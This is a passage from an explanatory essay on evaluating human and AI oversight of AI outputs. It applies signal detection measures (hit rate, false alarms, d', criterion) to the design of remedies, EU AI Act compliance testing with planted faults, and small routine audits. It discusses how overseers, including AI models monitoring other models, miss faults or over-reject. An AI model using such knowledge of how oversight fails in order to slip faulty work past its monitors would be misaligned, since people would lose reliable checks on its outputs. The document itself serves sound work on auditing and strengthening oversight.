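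An abstract for the example might read, "AI assistance improved human oversight, raising error detection from 70% to 80%." The figures are right, but most readers would conclude that the overseers had become better at telling faulty items from sound ones. A correct version is: "With AI advice, overseers rejected more faulty items (80% against 70%) and more sound ones (40% against 30%). They were more inclined to reject, and we detected no difference in sensitivity (change in d' +0.05, 95% interval −0.32 to +0.42)." If there is room for another sentence, it should give the break-even cost ratio at the base rate expected in use.

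### Remedies for each diagnosis

Low sensitivity calls for better evidence, training or tools. Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring, which help to choose among these remedies. Overseers must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the information is missing, the organisation can supply sources, logs or valid confidence figures. If overseers overlook it, a clearer display or better alerts may help. If they misread it, they may need training or a definition of what counts as a fault. Asking overseers to mark the passage that worried them would help to locate the problem. For AI overseers, Chen and colleagues suggest a more capable model.

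Whether a criterion is misplaced depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so the organisation has to state both first. It can then tell overseers how bad each kind of mistake is and give them feedback on both. Feedback on misses alone would teach them to reject more. The organisation can also change the defaults. If a form asks for a written reason only when someone rejects an item, rejecting takes more work than accepting, and asking for a reason either way would remove that pressure to accept. For AI overseers, Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising the other AI's account of its checks before the overseer sees it, or having one model verify the account and another judge the output. Their results give some support to removing the account, since overseers who saw none raised the fewest false alarms, but they did not test splitting the work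 between two models.

Urging vigilance is a poor remedy for weak discrimination. Suppose an organisation tells overseers with a d' of 1.05 and a neutral criterion to be more vigilant, and c falls to −0.5. They catch 85% of faults, up from 70%, but reject 49% of sound items, up from 30%. Training is just as poor a remedy for a misplaced criterion. The overseers with a d' of 2.56 and a c of +1.3 catch 49% of faults. They could catch 90% by moving their criterion to neutral, though they would then reject 10% of sound items instead of 0.5%. To reach 90% through training alone, with false alarms still at 0.5%, they would need a d' of about 3.9.

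Organisations can also send low-confidence rejections to a second reviewer, but this works only if overseers are less confident when they are wrong. Among Chen and colleagues' models, Gemma's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it rejected sound work and 91.3 when it correctly accepted it. Qwen, which raised the most false alarms, averaged 94.4 and 94.9, so a confidence cut-off would barely separate its wrong rejections from its right acceptances. An organisation that wants to filter rejections should also compare wrong rejections with right ones.

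### What regulators could ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Under Article 14, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, override its outputs and stop it. They must also enable overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

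That wording concerns awareness, which does not guarantee better verdicts, because an overseer who worries about over-reliance may only become readier to reject.

These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved amendments that keep the law's main provisions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Systems that conform to a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching requirements, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

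The standard on oversight is still a draft. The public in Germany could comment on its national edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), until 7 October 2026. The British standards body BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the standard as primarily for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN's table of contents lists "Testing for automation bias" as a separate clause from awareness of it. The testing clause is less than a page long, so regulators and evaluators will probably have to settle much of the method themselves.

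*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance. The first is a checklist audit, which might check whether overseers have learned about their tendency to overtrust AI and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could pass even if its oversight does not work. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This gives direct evidence of whether oversight works, but it requires specialists, the results may not transfer to other settings, and the test may need repeating when the AI or the staff change.

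Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would miss the most worrying case, in which the checklist results are clear and the overseers are all trained and have a stop button within reach, but they approve everything. Running a small test on every high-risk system, and a larger one where the stakes are higher, would be safer.

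A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) already describes part of such a test. It proposes a "forced error" mode in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice it, mark it as wrong and give the correct one. The guide describes analysing how people respond to these errors. Regulators should also ask for the responses to correct outputs in the same session, to calculate the false-alarm rate.

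Regulators could then set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate for a stated class of faults. A minimum d' would not be enough, since an overseer with a d' of 2 might catch only half the faults while rejecting 2% of sound items. Organisations should have to set the scoring and the limits before testing. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations could justify their choices afterwards. Someone independent should also choose the planted faults, because any overseer would score well on obvious ones.

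The Act itself comes close to setting a criterion for remote biometric identification. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each reviewer rejects 70% of wrong matches and 30% of correct ones, and their errors are independent. Because either can block a match, together they stop 91% of wrong matches and 51% of correct ones. Their combined d' is 1.32, up from 1.05, and c moves from zero to −0.68. The rule therefore improves discrimination somewhat and biases the process strongly toward rejection. That may well be the right choice when a false match could lead to an arrest.

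### A minimum version for routine audits

Full reporting would cost too much for many routine audits, and Langer and colleagues note that small businesses may have no compliance department at all. A useful minimum is one session with a mix of 50 faulty and 50 sound outputs, chosen and checked by someone outside the audited team. At five minutes per output, the session takes a little over eight hours of overseers' time. A one-page report can give the four counts, which response counts as positive, how the faults were chosen, the AI's version, the share of faulty outputs expected in use, and how many false alarms the organisation considers as bad as one miss.

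Suppose the overseers reject 40 of the 50 faulty outputs and 10 of the 50 sound ones. The 95% intervals are 67–89% for H and 11–33% for F, again treating the judgments as independent. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out rubber-stamping and to show that the overseers can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The audit can't show whether the AI's advice helped, because nobody worked without it, and the sample is too small to detect a moderate change since the last audit. Pooling four such audits over a year, each with new items, would halve the width of the intervals if the AI and the procedure stayed the same.

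Ordinary records take even less work to collect but cannot replace the planted faults. AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the person finally did, which shows how often people override the system. But to estimate misses, someone has to check the approved outputs for faults. In the example with 1% of items faulty, overseers approve 8,920 of 10,000 items, and only 10 of those are faulty. An auditor who rechecked 500 approvals would most likely find none, whereas the session with planted faults contains 50 faults.
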